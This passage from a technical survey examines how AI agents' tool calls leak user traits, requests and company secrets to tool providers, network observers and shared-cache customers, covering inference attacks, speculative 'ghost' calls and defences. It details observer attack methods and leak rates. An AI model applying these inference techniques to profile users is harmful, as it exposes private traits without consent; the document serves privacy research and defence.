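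*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) acknowledges that the security proof for its system, Fides, covers data that an agent copies into a call but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls or in what order. Timing and packet length are outside the model. To close the gap, Fides would have to forbid almost any call that outsiders can see once the agent has read something private, which the paper considers too restrictive. Fetching a fixed set of pages regardless of the user's needs is more effective against SNOOP because it hides which pages the agent would have chosen.

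### The earlier attacks tested again

Liang and colleagues also tried two passive attacks on the same tasks. Jeong and colleagues' attack, which is based on lists of visited sites, had an F1 score of 0.73 on the StackExchange questions and 0.08 on the iKAT dialogues. AgentPrint, which Zhang and colleagues built for encrypted packets, was right 43% of the time on StackExchange and 16% on iKAT. A third attack, *SkillWatermark* (2026), actively alters an agent's traffic when certain keywords appear. It scored 69% on StackExchange and 67% on iKAT, counting only cases where the alteration occurred.

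The scores can't be ranked against each other or against SNOOP's, because each attack had its own target and metric. The site-list attack had to name the general subject of a question on StackExchange, but on iKAT it had to infer groups of personal traits from several turns. Its fall from 0.73 to 0.08 may therefore be due as much to the harder target as to the dialogues. The attack also had fewer clues, about 40 list entries per task after filtering, compared with 65 to 78 domains per request for GPT Researcher in the original study.

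AgentPrint was also used for a new task, sorting traffic into broad categories of private information instead of recognising agents. For iKAT, it was tested on personas it had not been trained on, only about five of the 26. Health accounts for 12 of the 22 conversation topics in iKAT. If the categories matched the study's topic groups, always answering "health" would probably have been right far more than 16% of the time. AgentPrint's low score would then suggest a poor classifier rather than a lack of information in the packets.

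## What query wording reveals after names are removed

Tool providers receive an agent's parameters as readable text, so they don't have to decode packets or interpret clicks. A filter can delete names and account numbers, but the tool still needs details such as the dates of a trip or the ingredients to avoid, and these also describe the user. Researchers have measured how well an observer can use such details to infer a person's traits, the request behind a call and the contents of a company's private documents.

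### Clues that name nobody

*Shadow Data in Tool Calls*, a USENIX talk abstract about a prototype smart-home agent, gives the example of a user who asks about the weather at their doctor's office. The agent sends the office's exact coordinates to a weather service. The coordinates contain no name, but a map shows that they belong to a clinic, and repeated calls show how often the user goes there. In preliminary tests, most of the prototype's calls contained personal or otherwise sensitive details in the parameters alone.

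Diets, budgets and travel times can also point to sensitive traits. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied the messages that AI assistants write to hotels, restaurants and colleagues. An agent that books through a tool would put much the same wording into a special-requests field, although the messages in the study were not tool calls. Each assistant had notes about an invented user, including three records that pointed to one sensitive trait. A second model read only the assistant's message and guessed the trait. The first two columns below give examples from the study, and the third adds other explanations that would fit.

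| Trait | Wording that pointed to it | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Low-sodium option, no added salt | Personal taste |
| Type 1 diabetes | Mini-fridge for temperature-sensitive medication | A different medicine that must stay cold |
| Pregnancy | Fully cooked food, aisle seat, access to a toilet | A recent stomach infection |
| Judaism | Back before sundown on Friday | Dislike of driving in the dark |
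| Islam | Dish cooked without wine, no pork in shared dishes | A guest's diet |
| Low income | A longer ride to save money | An employer's travel budget |

Huang and colleagues used only tasks that an assistant could complete without revealing a sensitive trait. When they told the assistants not to overshare, three of the five models named the trait in fewer than 1% of cases, but a second model could still guess it from their messages in 16% to 25% of cases. These figures exclude guesses that also succeeded when the assistant had no sensitive records. However, the second model had three guesses for each message, and a case counted as a leak if any of five messages gave the trait away, so the rate for a single message would be lower.

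Removing the name of the trait from the assistant's notes made almost no difference, because the remaining details led the assistant to make the same requests. Huang and colleagues rewrote the records so that, for example, a tax document still listed insulin and glucose monitors but no longer mentioned diabetes. With the instruction not to overshare still in place, the second model's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the assistants, compared with 21.0% before the change.

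Search terms that are each common can also be rare in combination. Suppose that in a city of 800,000 adults, one in 20 is vegan, one in 50 uses a wheelchair and one in 100 is learning Welsh. If these traits are independent, only about eight people have all three. A search for vegan restaurants with step-free access near a Welsh evening class could point to a very small group, although the searcher might be planning for a friend.

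### Inferring a profile from one trace

Duan and colleagues built a benchmark, PrivacyTrace, to measure how much such clues reveal in tool calls. They generated 1,000 synthetic profiles that match population statistics for adults in 26 countries. Each profile has 17 attributes:

- age, sex, ethnicity, citizenship, current location and birthplace
- education, income, occupation, relationship status and religion
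- one physical and one mental condition, either of which can be "none"
- name, email address, phone number and government identity number

For each profile, a language model wrote four tasks, one each about travel, health, shopping and career learning. It was instructed to leave out identifiers and unrelated sensitive facts. Another model played the user, and an agent carried out each task with real tools from 25 MCP servers. This produced 4,000 traces with 67,950 tool calls.

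The attacker was a language model that read a trace and had to give a value for every attribute, even without evidence. It was right 26.25% of the time, while the same model's prior guesses were right 17.97% of the time. That is about 4.5 of 17 attributes correct per trace, compared with 3.1.

The four identifiers lower both figures because they are almost impossible to guess. The attacker recovered only 35 of 16,000 (34 names and one phone number). For the other 13 attributes, the attacker succeeded about 34% of the time, compared with roughly 23% for the prior guess.

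The people in PrivacyTrace are fictional, so an attacker couldn't look them up online the way the agent tested by Lermen and colleagues looked up real people. The 35 identifiers therefore don't show that real users would stay anonymous.

The attacker was most accurate on citizenship (58%), religion (50%), ethnicity (50%) and current location (38%). An observer who always answered "China" would get about 27% of citizenships right, because the profiles are distributed across the 26 countries in proportion to population, and one who always answered "South Asian" would get roughly 30% of ethnicities right. The attacker did much better than that, but its correct guesses are linked, because it can use one place name in a query to guess where someone lives, and from that their citizenship, ethnicity and religion.

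The prior guess could also have been more accurate. The model that made it was given the list of attributes but not the fact that about half the profiles came from China or India, and its settings added some randomness to its answers. An observer familiar with their own customers would probably guess better, so the true advantage of seeing a trace may be smaller than 8 percentage points.

Shopping traces revealed the most, with a success rate of 32%, followed by travel (28%), health (23%) and career learning (22%). Health may rank low because only two of the 17 attributes concern health, while shopping and travel queries contain places, products and budgets. Servers for geocoding (turning addresses into coordinates), flight search, web search, weather and time leaked the most.

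Replacing the attacker's model changed little. Four models from different companies scored between 25% and 28%, at about 1 to 27 cents per trace. DeepSeek-V4-Flash planned the tasks, played the users, ran the agent and served as the main attacker, so its score could have come from recognising its own stereotypes. Two of the other three models scored higher, which makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation for the results. Stereotypes that all four shared could still have helped.

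Duan and colleagues also tested whether the attacker could tell which attributes a trace gave evidence about. It marked about three per trace, and 46% of its values for those were right. The same model then saw only the marked values, without the trace, and filled in the rest. It was right 21.8% of the time, slightly more often than a prior guess about the same attributes (18.5%).

### Parameters, results and metadata compared

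To find out which part of a call reveals the most, Duan and colleagues hid some of the fields from the attacker.

| What the attacker sees | Success | Attributes right, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prior guess) | 17.97% | 3.1 |
| Metadata and call order | 14.53% | 2.5 |
| Metadata, order and results | 24.54% | 4.2 |
| Metadata, order and parameters | 27.71% | 4.7 |
| Complete trace | 26.25% | 4.5 |

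Query parameters revealed more about the user than the results did, because an agent chooses parameters to fit the user, while results often include options that don't. For example, a query for halal restaurants under £15 suggests the user's diet and budget, while the list of 20 restaurants returned mostly shows what is in the neighbourhood.

These parameters had not been filtered for names. The tasks left out personal identifiers, but the queries still contained place names. A strict filter would remove those too, which would lower the 27.71% by an amount nobody has measured.

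The metadata score is lower than the prior guess, which suggests that the attacker is weak as well as the signal. Unusable outputs counted as errors, but they probably don't explain the drop. About 19% of outputs would have had to be unusable, and with complete traces only 11 of 4,000 attempts failed.

The 55 traces without any visible calls suggest a better explanation. The attacker was right about only 13.9% of the attributes in these traces, although it had no clues that could mislead it. The difference from the prior guess probably comes from the instructions. For the prior guess, the model had to name the most likely value, while for the attack it had to infer values from a trace, which may have made it less likely to choose the most common answers. With so few traces, the 13.9% is uncertain by at least a percentage point, and these users may not be typical.

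If an empty trace gives about 14%, metadata at 14.5% added almost nothing for this attacker. The signal may well be weak, since most people who plan a trip need the same flight, map and weather tools. But the attacker was also weak, because it had no labelled examples from which to learn, say, that people with a certain condition use one tool unusually often. A classifier trained on thousands of traces might find such patterns, as website fingerprinting classifiers do in packets. The traces also contained no timing data.

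Adding results to the parameters lowered the score from 27.71% to 26.25%, another sign that the attacker used its evidence badly. A complete trace averaged about 49,000 tokens, so the attacker may have missed the useful clues among results that had little to do with the user.

### One server, one task or four linked tasks

A tool provider that sees only the calls to its own server learns much of what the whole trace reveals. In a matched comparison, the attacker was right 24.2% of the time with one server's calls and 27.3% with the whole task, compared with 18.0% when guessing from the prior alone. One server's calls thus gave about two-thirds of the attacker's advantage over the prior, so splitting a task among several providers gives the user only limited protection.

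Success also rose with the number of calls, from 21% for traces with one to five calls to 29% for those with 21 to 40. Duan and colleagues didn't cut the same traces to different lengths, so the difference could come from the kinds of task that need many calls.

When the attacker could link a user's four traces, it was right 32.77% of the time, or about 5.6 attributes out of 17. That is 6.5 percentage points more than for an average single trace. But the shopping traces alone gave 31.86%, so an observer who already had a user's shopping trace would have gained less than one percentage point from the other three. The gain may be small because the four traces repeat the same clues, such as the user's city. The attacker may also have struggled to combine four traces, since it did worse with results than without them.

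In practice, linking could reveal more or less than it does in PrivacyTrace, which links one task from each of four areas. That setup resembles a gateway that handles all of a user's calls. A flight-search company would instead link many flight searches. These would repeat some clues but could also reveal habits that no single search shows, such as a monthly trip to the same town known for its hospital.

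### Why a request is easier to recover than a trait

An observer may care more about what a user wants now than about who the user is. Yao and colleagues tested how well a tool provider could recover a user's current request. Their attack, IntentMiner, uses a language model to analyze each tool call. The model infers the call's purpose from the tool's name and description, adds details from the parameters, and uses the result to check or correct that inference. It then combines its inferences for all the calls into one statement of what the user wants.

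The test used ToolACE, a collection of simulated conversations, 1,043 of which contained tool calls. Three other models judged whether the inferred request matched the original. The match rate ranged from 73% to 86% across the six attacking models, and four exceeded 83%. The same models did about 17% worse on average when given simpler instructions.

Hiding any one of the three sources of information lowered the match rate by 14% to 22%, so the attack would still have succeeded in over 60% of cases without the parameters. But it recovered less detail, with the share of names and places recovered from the original request falling by 18% to 20%. For a question about the languages of Brazil, the attacker could tell only that someone was asking whether Portuguese was common in "a specific country".

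A high match rate doesn't mean that the attacker worked out a secret. In one example, a lawyer's agent prepares for a software licence negotiation. The attacker correctly infers that the user wants a negotiating strategy that reflects the client's priorities, but the parameters already list those priorities in order, from a non-disclosure agreement down to flexible user limits. The other side would learn far more from the parameters than from the inferred request. In another example, the attacker concludes that someone is examining a bank "for potential investment or lending decisions", when the user was considering only investment.

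ToolACE also contains few sensitive requests. Only 204 of its 11,300 conversations include the word "health", and some of those are about the health of the environment. Yao and colleagues did not test a prior guess either, though a tool's name often reveals most of the purpose.

The success rates of IntentMiner and PrivacyTrace can't be compared directly, because getting a judge to accept a guessed request is easier than guessing an exact birthplace. There is still good reason to expect requests to leak more than lasting traits, since an agent has to put much of the request into its calls to get useful results. A lasting trait appears only if it affects the request, and even then the call often fits several traits. For example, a search for low-sodium recipes reveals what the user wants, but the user may be on a low-sodium diet or cooking for a parent who is.

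Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, built an attack that infers what an agent has stored about its user from choices that requests leave open. The attacker is someone who deals with the user's agent, such as a collaborator, and sends it ordinary requests. If the agent recommends vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned a diet, the attacker suspects that it has stored the user's diet. The attacker repeats the request and then changes the task, for example by asking for catering. A vegetarian menu supports the suspicion, and a meat-heavy one counts against it. If the request itself asks for vegetarian food, the attacker doesn't count the answer as evidence.

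A tool provider that sees only an agent's calls can't tell whether "vegetarian" in a restaurant search came from the agent's memory, the user's instructions that day or a guest's needs. But it can look for repetition. If the same word appears in a restaurant search, an airline meal request and a recipe query months apart, a lasting preference is much more likely.

### How separate searches reveal a company's secret

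Companies face a related problem, the mosaic effect, when an agent reads private documents and searches the web. This is the long-recognised risk that pieces of information reveal more together than separately. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured it with 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which one answer helps to pose the next. Of these tasks, 790 require both company documents and web pages. The companies and their documents are fictional.

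The observer could be a search provider, a company that relays the queries or the maker of a browser extension. It sees every web query in order, but not the documents, the agent's reasoning or its answers. Query wording can also reach people who weren't meant to see it. heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* describes entries resembling ChatGPT prompts in a service that shows website owners which Google searches returned their pages. OpenAI didn't directly confirm that it had forwarded prompts, but said it had fixed an error.

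One task involves Lee's Market, a fictional retailer whose online traffic grew by 15% in 2020, according to a private document. The leak develops in four steps:

1. The agent has to find the growth figure. It searches the web for it twice, naming the company and the year.
2. It finds the figure, 15%, in the company's own files. The observer doesn't see this.
3. The next question depends on that number. It might ask, for instance, in which year Instagram's share of content was 15%. The agent puts the number into a new web query.
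4. The observer notices that the agent stopped looking for the growth figure and began using 15%. It concludes that Lee's Market's traffic grew by 15% in 2020.

No single query connects the company, its traffic and the number. A filter that deleted "Lee's Market" would break the connection for a stranger, but not for a search provider that knows which company's account the queries come from. The observer could also be wrong, since the 15% might have come from another source. The guess is a good one in MosaicLeaks because each task uses the answer to one question in the next, which real research does less consistently.

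Some leaks in the benchmark are nearly verbatim. In an example about MediConn Solutions, a fictional healthcare company, three queries ask by what percentage a new system shortened consultations. The fourth contains the company's name, "consultation time reduction" and "15%". Gurung and colleagues present this as a mosaic, but the fourth query alone reveals the fact. Their scores therefore combine verbatim and inferential leakage.

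### Three levels of leakage

Gurung and colleagues defined the secrets by using a language model, StepFun 3.5 Flash, to extract 3,686 questions and short answers from the company documents. The same model then served as the observer and judged the observer's success. The last column shows the results with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the research agent.

| Level | What the observer has to do | Tasks with a leak |
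|---|---|---|
| Intent | Guess which questions the agent is researching | 51.1% |
| Answer | Answer questions about the private documents | 18.7% |
| Full information | State private facts without seeing any questions | 11.7% |

The observer's task is easier at the answer level, because a question such as "What was Lee's Market's 2020 traffic growth?" shows what to look for. At the full-information level, the observer has to recognise the secret without such a question, as a real observer would.

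The main leakage score for Qwen3-4B was 34.0%. This score excludes intent and is the share of tasks in which any answer or unprompted claim fully or partly matches a private fact. The two lower rows of the table count only full matches and add up to 30.4%, so at least 3.6 percentage points come from tasks with only partial matches.

The 34.0% figure comes from tasks designed to tempt an agent into leaking. While building the chains, Gurung and colleagues kept a question only if the previous answer appeared in at least one of a few trial web queries. The 344 tasks covered only one company, and the observer saw all of a task's queries with no others mixed in. The company's name appeared in 43% of Qwen3-4B's web queries, so much of this leakage depends on wording that a name filter could remove.

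The study did not measure how often an observer would guess the secrets correctly without seeing any queries. Some successes could therefore be luck, because many of the secrets are round percentages and one correct guess is enough for a task to count. However, luck probably explains little of the 34.0%, since the same observer succeeded in only 1.9% of tasks when another agent, Gemma 4 31B, was told to protect company information.

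When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced StepFun as both observer and judge on 100 of the tasks, the main score rose from 38% to 52%, and success at guessing the research questions rose from 51% to 96%. Full matches at the answer level hardly changed, at 19% and 18%. Opus may have been better at making claims from the queries, more generous as a judge, or both. The results can't separate these explanations because Opus took over both roles.

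### What task training and privacy prompts change

Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to research better by rewarding it for searching in the right place and choosing the right document. The share of tasks it solved rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but leakage also rose, from 34.0% to 51.8%. The training did not reward leaks, but the agent learned to search more, and its web queries per task increased from 3.8 to 7.4.

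The extra queries could account for the whole increase in leakage. If each query has the same independent chance of leaking information, the expected leakage after training is 1 − (1 − 0.34)^(7.4/3.8), or about 55%. That is slightly more than the measured 51.8%.

Another model, OLMo-3-7B, doesn't fit this explanation. Its leakage rose from 25.9% to 43.9% after the same kind of training, although its web queries rose only from 4.3 to 4.8 per task. Its searches of the company's documents increased far more, from 2.4 to 8.7 per task. A more capable agent may therefore leak more because it finds more private material to put into its queries.

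A privacy prompt is the simplest countermeasure. The researchers told the agents that outsiders might see their web queries and asked them not to reveal company information. The effect varied widely between models.

| Research agent | Leakage | Leakage with privacy prompt | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.0% | 25.5% | 48.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.4% | 27.2% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
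| StepFun 3.5 Flash | 39.6% | 39.9% | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.9% | 34.8% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 19.1% | 17.9% | 15.2% | 25.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.7% | 1.9% | 63.6% | 60.8% |

With the prompt, Qwen3-4B sent 3.2 web queries per task instead of 3.8. By the same rough calculation as before, this would lower its leakage to between 29% and 30%, accounting for about half of the measured drop. Gurung and colleagues also attribute the prompt's effect mainly to fewer queries rather than more careful wording. After task training, the prompt no longer reduced Qwen3-4B's leakage, which stayed at 52%.

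Gemma 4 31B solved the most tasks and leaked the least, even without the prompt, so good research doesn't require an agent to reveal what it has read. Qwen3-4B leaked much less when its training rewarded good research and penalised revealing queries, or when a filter deleted names before each search.

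## What calls made in advance and then abandoned reveal

Gurung and colleagues found that agents that send more queries tend to leak more, but their agents sent each query in order to use the result. Some agent software also makes speculative calls, which are tool calls sent before it is clear whether the agent will need the result. If the agent does need it, the result is ready. If not, the software discards the result, but the recipient has already seen what the call contained.

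### Why agent software guesses ahead

An ordinary agent waits for each tool's reply before it continues. *Act While Thinking* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that tools took 35% to 61% of a request's total time. Its system starts likely calls early, which shortened tasks by up to 48.5%. The gain depends on how slow the tools are relative to the model. In one benchmark in *ETA* (2026), the model reasoned for so long that tools took only 4.1% of the time, so early calls could speed up the agent by a factor of at most 1.043.

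*Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (Nichols, Jekel and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that sends the user's prompt to both the main model and a smaller, faster one. The small model soon proposes a tool call, and the software starts it and stores the result. When the main model finishes, the software checks whether that model asked for the same tool with the same parameters. The system by Sui and colleagues instead looks for patterns in old traces. For example, agents often open the first result after a successful search, so the system fetches that page without waiting for the model.

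Many of these calls are bound to be wrong. Sui and colleagues' single best guess was right at most 27.8% of the time, but their system could send several guesses at once, and one of them matched the agent's next call in up to 93.8% of cases. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance that at least one of k guesses succeeds as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability that each guess is right. With p = 0.3, making three guesses instead of one raises the chance from 30% to 66%, but the agent's next step uses at most one of the three calls.

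Designers usually let a call go out early only if it changes nothing. Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, sorted tools by hand into those that only read information, which may run early, and those that modify something, which must wait. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) likewise treats database reads and page visits as safe, and *SPECMEM* (2026) relies on the side effects declared for each tool. Ye and colleagues assume that abandoned calls have no externally visible side effects, and give web searches and email lookups as examples. These rules prevent unwanted actions, such as booking a flight, but still let search engines receive unnecessary queries.

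At least one commercial product works this way. According to *Speculative replies & turn confirmation*, a page in Deepgram's documentation for its voice agents, the software by default sends a tool call before it is sure that the user has finished speaking. If the user carries on, the software cancels the call, but the receiving server may already have run it. Developers can make a tool wait, which Deepgram recommends for actions that can't be undone.

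### Exposure added by unneeded calls

Mohammadi and colleagues, who call abandoned calls of this kind "ghost tool calls", give the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent's software sends three queries within a quarter of a second:

| Time | Receiver | Query | Used in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | Search engine | "tenant rights lease termination penalty" | Yes |
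| 0.15 s | Search engine | "available apartments near me" | No |
| 0.25 s | Loan-rate service | "current personal loan rates" | No |

In a longer version, a search about eviction law leads the agent to the loan query. The search engine can now infer that the user is looking for somewhere to live and may be facing eviction, and the loan service can infer that someone wants to borrow money, even though the user asked about none of these things.

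These queries reflect the agent's guesses about the user, who may already have savings and a new home. They reveal the user's situation only to the extent that those guesses are correct, so an observer who takes them at face value could record something false.

Let S be all the calls an agent sends, C the calls whose results it uses, and Oᵢ the part of a trace that observer i can see. The added exposure is

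Δᵢ = Oᵢ(S) \ Oᵢ(C),

which means everything the observer sees in S that it would not have seen if the agent had sent only C from the start. For the search engine in the shorter example, this is the apartment search. For the loan service it is everything, because without speculation it would have received no call. A call that the agent does use can also add exposure if it goes out early, since a provider that records times sees it arrive sooner.

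### How much abandoned calls revealed

Mohammadi and colleagues tested how well a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, could identify the sensitive topic behind a task by observing the agent's calls. The model chose one topic from a list. In the first test, the researchers wrote 30 tasks by hand and kept the needed calls fixed. The model was right 44% of the time when it saw only the needed calls and 97% when it also saw the speculative ones.

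The average number of calls rose from about one to four per task. By the formula in the first section, the information revealed rose from 1.2 to 4.5 bits, out of a possible 4.9. The needed calls were the same in both cases, so the abandoned calls must account for the difference. But no language model planned the calls, so the size of the difference depends on how revealing the prepared calls were.

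When a language model did the planning, it typically proposed eight speculative calls per task, and the agent abandoned 82% to 89% of them. The observer did much worse in these tests:

| Test | Topics to choose from | Random guess | Needed calls only | With speculative calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, fixed plans | 30 | 3.3% | 44.4% | 96.7% |
| 30 tasks, planned by a model | 30 | 3.3% | 34.4% | 48.9% |
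| 150 tasks, planned by a model | 150 | 0.7% | 8.0% | 10.4% |

The rates in the last row are low largely because the observer had to choose among 150 topics. The 10.4% there is about 16 times the rate of random guessing, and the 48.9% in the row above is about 15 times. The 150 topics also come from only six areas, such as health and employment, so many are similar, and a near miss counts as an error. When the observer had to pick the true topic from a list with ten unrelated ones, it was right 90% to 93% of the time.

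The longer list alone does not explain why the added exposure shrank from 52 percentage points to 14 and then to 2.4. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the needed calls were no longer fixed in the later tests. The model's guesses may also have revealed less than the prepared ones.

The 2.4-point difference could be due to chance. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 450 trials are three runs of the same 150 tasks, so they are not fully independent. In the same test, a rule that allowed only read-only tools appeared to increase leakage by 2.0 points, which did pass the threshold. All five tools in the test only looked things up, so the rule should have let through practically the same calls. If chance can produce a gap of that size, the 2.4 points are weak evidence that abandoned calls added much to what the needed calls had already revealed.

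An observer of real users would also see many tasks with no sensitive topic. The researchers tested this case with 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a public collection, and let the observer answer "none". The observer named the right topic in 75% of the 20 sensitive tasks, whose prompts often stated the topic directly, but it also reported a sensitive topic in 33% of the 46 neutral tasks. If one real task in 20 were sensitive, only about 11% of the observer's positive answers would be correct.

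### Which fields gave the topic away

Hiding the names of the tools made no difference. In the 30 tasks planned by a model, the observer was right 49% of the time with or without them. A smaller test with nine tasks compared the other fields:

| What the observer sees | Topics identified, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Tool names, parameters and destinations | 9 |
| Tool names and parameters | 9 |
| Tool names and destinations | 5 |
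| Tool names only | 3 |

The parameters were enough for the observer to identify all nine topics. Many of the web addresses in the test also contained the name of the topic, and Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that such revealing destinations amplify the leak. But the observer's score was already perfect, so destinations could not have improved it. In the 150-task test, replacing all addresses with neutral ones changed the observer's success rate from 11.3% to 12.7%, a difference within the range of chance. Destinations therefore seem to matter mainly to an observer who can't read the parameters.

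In another 30 tasks, modelled on office work, every call went to a neutral address such as "/api/search". The observer still identified the topic every time, although it had fewer topics to choose from.

### Log readers, network operators and other customers

A reader of shortened logs learned almost as much as a tool provider. The log contained tool names, a summary of up to 20 characters for each parameter, the privacy policy's decision on the call, and the call's duration to the nearest tenth of a second. Averaged over 12 policies, the same model identified the topic 24% of the time from the log and 26% of the time from the provider's full view. In the lease example, a log that keeps the first 20 characters of each query would show "tenant rights lease" and "available apartments". The result does not apply to logs that omit parameters, as OpenTelemetry recommends by default.

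An observer who saw only the host, port, size and timing of each call was right 4% of the time, barely more than the 3.3% expected from random guessing. A network operator might learn more from speculative calls in practice. The host names in the test did not reflect the topic, whereas the name of a clinic's website would. The tools were also simulated, so their replies probably varied less in size and delay than those of real services.

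The fourth observer was another customer sharing a cache of tool results. *Cortex* (2025) explains that such caches are used because agents often request the same information. As with a shared prompt cache, the customer can check whether the answer to its own query was already stored. An attacker with a prepared set of queries for each possible topic identified all nine topics, but one that had to learn from other tasks which queries belonged to which topic identified none.

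The second result was almost inevitable because each topic had only one task, so setting that task aside for the test left the attacker with no example of the topic to learn from. The nine successes are a best case, since the attacker knew the possible topics and did not have to infer stored answers from noisy delays, because the test marked them directly. A real attacker's success would fall somewhere between these two results, depending on how well it could predict an agent's queries. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) notes that existing systems lack ways to keep customers separate in a cache that many agents share.

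### Policies before and after a call leaves

Mohammadi and colleagues ran the same speculative calls through different policies. The table shows how often the observer identified the topic in the 150-task test and in a separate test of 30 tasks about health, employment and finance. In the 30-task test, another language model also judged whether the agent had completed the task.

| Policy | Topic identified, 150 tasks | Topic identified, 30 tasks | Task success, 30 tasks |
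|---|---|---|---|
| Send every call unchanged | 10.4% | 25.6% | 78.3% |
| Clean up the record afterwards | 10.4% | 23.3% | 78.3% |
| Allow only read-only tools | 12.4% | 23.3% | 77.8% |
| Allow only approved tools | 10.4% | 25.6% | 77.2% |
| Remove personal data by pattern | 11.8% | 21.1% | 80.0% |
| Delay uncertain calls | 8.0% | 4.4% | 79.4% |
| Rewrite sensitive parameters | 2.9% | 3.3% | 79.4% |
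| Answer from a local substitute | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| Send no speculative calls | 8.0% | 6.7% | 83.3% |

Cleaning up afterwards fails because the provider already has the query. Allow-lists and read-only limits also fail, since web search is an approved, read-only tool. Software that removes personal data runs before the call is sent, but it looks for strings such as names and phone numbers, and "current personal loan rates" contains none. A stricter policy modelled on the data-tracking defence Fides did no better, with 13.1% in the 150-task test.

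Rewriting replaces a revealing query with a generic one. A local substitute answers from a trusted source inside the user's or company's own system, so no query leaves that system. Both scored lower than an agent that sent no speculative calls, which means they also hid calls the agent needed. The prototype kept using the local answer even after a guess proved right. Sending the real query at that point would improve the answer but reveal the topic again.

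The test with fixed plans shows the effect of these policies on abandoned calls more clearly, because the needed call still went out under local substitution. Local substitution reduced the observer's success from 97% to 42%, about the same as without speculation (44%). Rewriting reduced it to 53%, so some of the generic queries still revealed the topic.

Delay holds back a call until the agent has chosen its next step, unless the model puts the probability that the call will be needed above a set threshold. At a threshold of 30%, agents sent 5.4 calls per task and the observer was right 12.0% of the time. At 90%, they sent about one call and the observer was right 5.8% of the time. The study gives two figures for the 70% threshold in the 150-task test, 8.0% and 4.7%, without explaining the difference. The model also overestimated how often its speculative calls would be used, giving them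 an average probability of 35% to 39% when the agent used only 11% to 18% of them.

Task success differed too little between policies to rank them, and with only 30 tasks, a real drop of several points could go unnoticed. The simulated tools may also have hidden such a drop, since a vague query to a real search engine can return useless results. On DuckDuckGo, a real search engine, rewriting reduced the observer's success from 49% to 4%, but the study doesn't report whether the answers got worse.

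The policies preserved most of the time saved by speculation. In a test with at least three speculative calls per task, sending them all unchanged shortened the typical task from 5.00 to 4.38 seconds, a saving of 12.3%. Rewriting the calls saved 11.3%, and local substitution saved 9.6%. Delaying them saved 12.9%, which is surprising if the delay policy held back as many calls as it did in the 150-task test.

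The prototype's weakest part is the automatic labeller that decides which calls to change. It agreed with Claude Opus 4.7 on the sensitivity of the parameters in only 31% of 394 calls. It never read the parameters and labelled them all "intent-revealing". The low leakage with rewriting therefore comes from a system that treated harmless queries as sensitive too. A more selective labeller would leave harmless queries unchanged but could miss sensitive ones. When the researchers made it wrongly mark 20% of sensitive fields as public, the observer's success rose to 5.8% with rewriting and 7.8% with local substitution, compared with 11.6% when every call went out unchanged.

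Mohammadi and colleagues prove that a check before dispatch can keep forbidden fields out of the added exposure. The proof assumes correct labels, which the prototype doesn't have. It also assumes every call passes through the check before reaching any log, cache or retry queue. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) applies a similar check to each value in ordinary calls, which the agent makes after deciding it needs the tool.

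## Which defences reduce the leakage, and at what cost

A policy can stop speculative calls, which the agent may never need, but the agent needs most of its calls to do its work. Defences for those calls add fake requests, send fewer real ones, weaken the link between what the user needs and what the agent requests, reword queries, or disguise the traffic. Some add only a fraction of a second of delay, while others require several times as many page downloads. Most protect against only one or two kinds of observer.

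### Decoy requests

TrackMeNot, a browser extension from 2006, sent made-up queries to search engines in the background to hide a user's real searches among them. Peddinti and Saxena (2010), in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, found that classifiers could separate these decoys from the user's own searches. A decoy helps only if the observer can't recognise it, and a query made up without regard to the user's interests tends to stand out.

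Jeong and colleagues based their defence on TrackMeNot, but used a language model to write more convincing decoys. If a user asks about Swahili food, the decoys might ask about Italian cuisine and modern American dishes. The agent works on all the requests at once and returns only the report for the real request, while the internet provider sees the sites from every request mixed together. The table uses the same 0-to-1 ratings as before.

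| Sites the attacker sees | Purpose | Type of source | Meaning | Entities | Same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real request only | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| With one decoy | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| With three decoys | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| With five decoys | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| With five decoys, all sites shuffled | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

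The first decoy produced most of the reduction in leakage. The test used only 20 prompts, so the further reduction from four more decoys could be due to chance. Jeong and colleagues report in their published abstract that the defences reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average, which matches the average relative fall with five decoys across the study's six measures. The stricter "same task" rating accounts for much of that figure, and without it the average fall is about 23.5%.

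The attacker did better when all the sites were shuffled, although shuffling was meant to strengthen the defence. This is possibly because an unshuffled list keeps each request's sites in order, which may lead the attacker to reconstruct a decoy in detail. A shuffled list may lead to a vaguer guess that partly fits every request, which earns credit on four of the five ratings.

Adding five decoys means running the agent six times and making over 400 site visits instead of about 70. Decoys also give less protection than they seem to when the secret is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns a certain illness, and an observer who sees six requests can tell that one of them does, but not which of the six is real. The probability that the user asked about the illness is then one in six, over 160 times the original one in 1,000.

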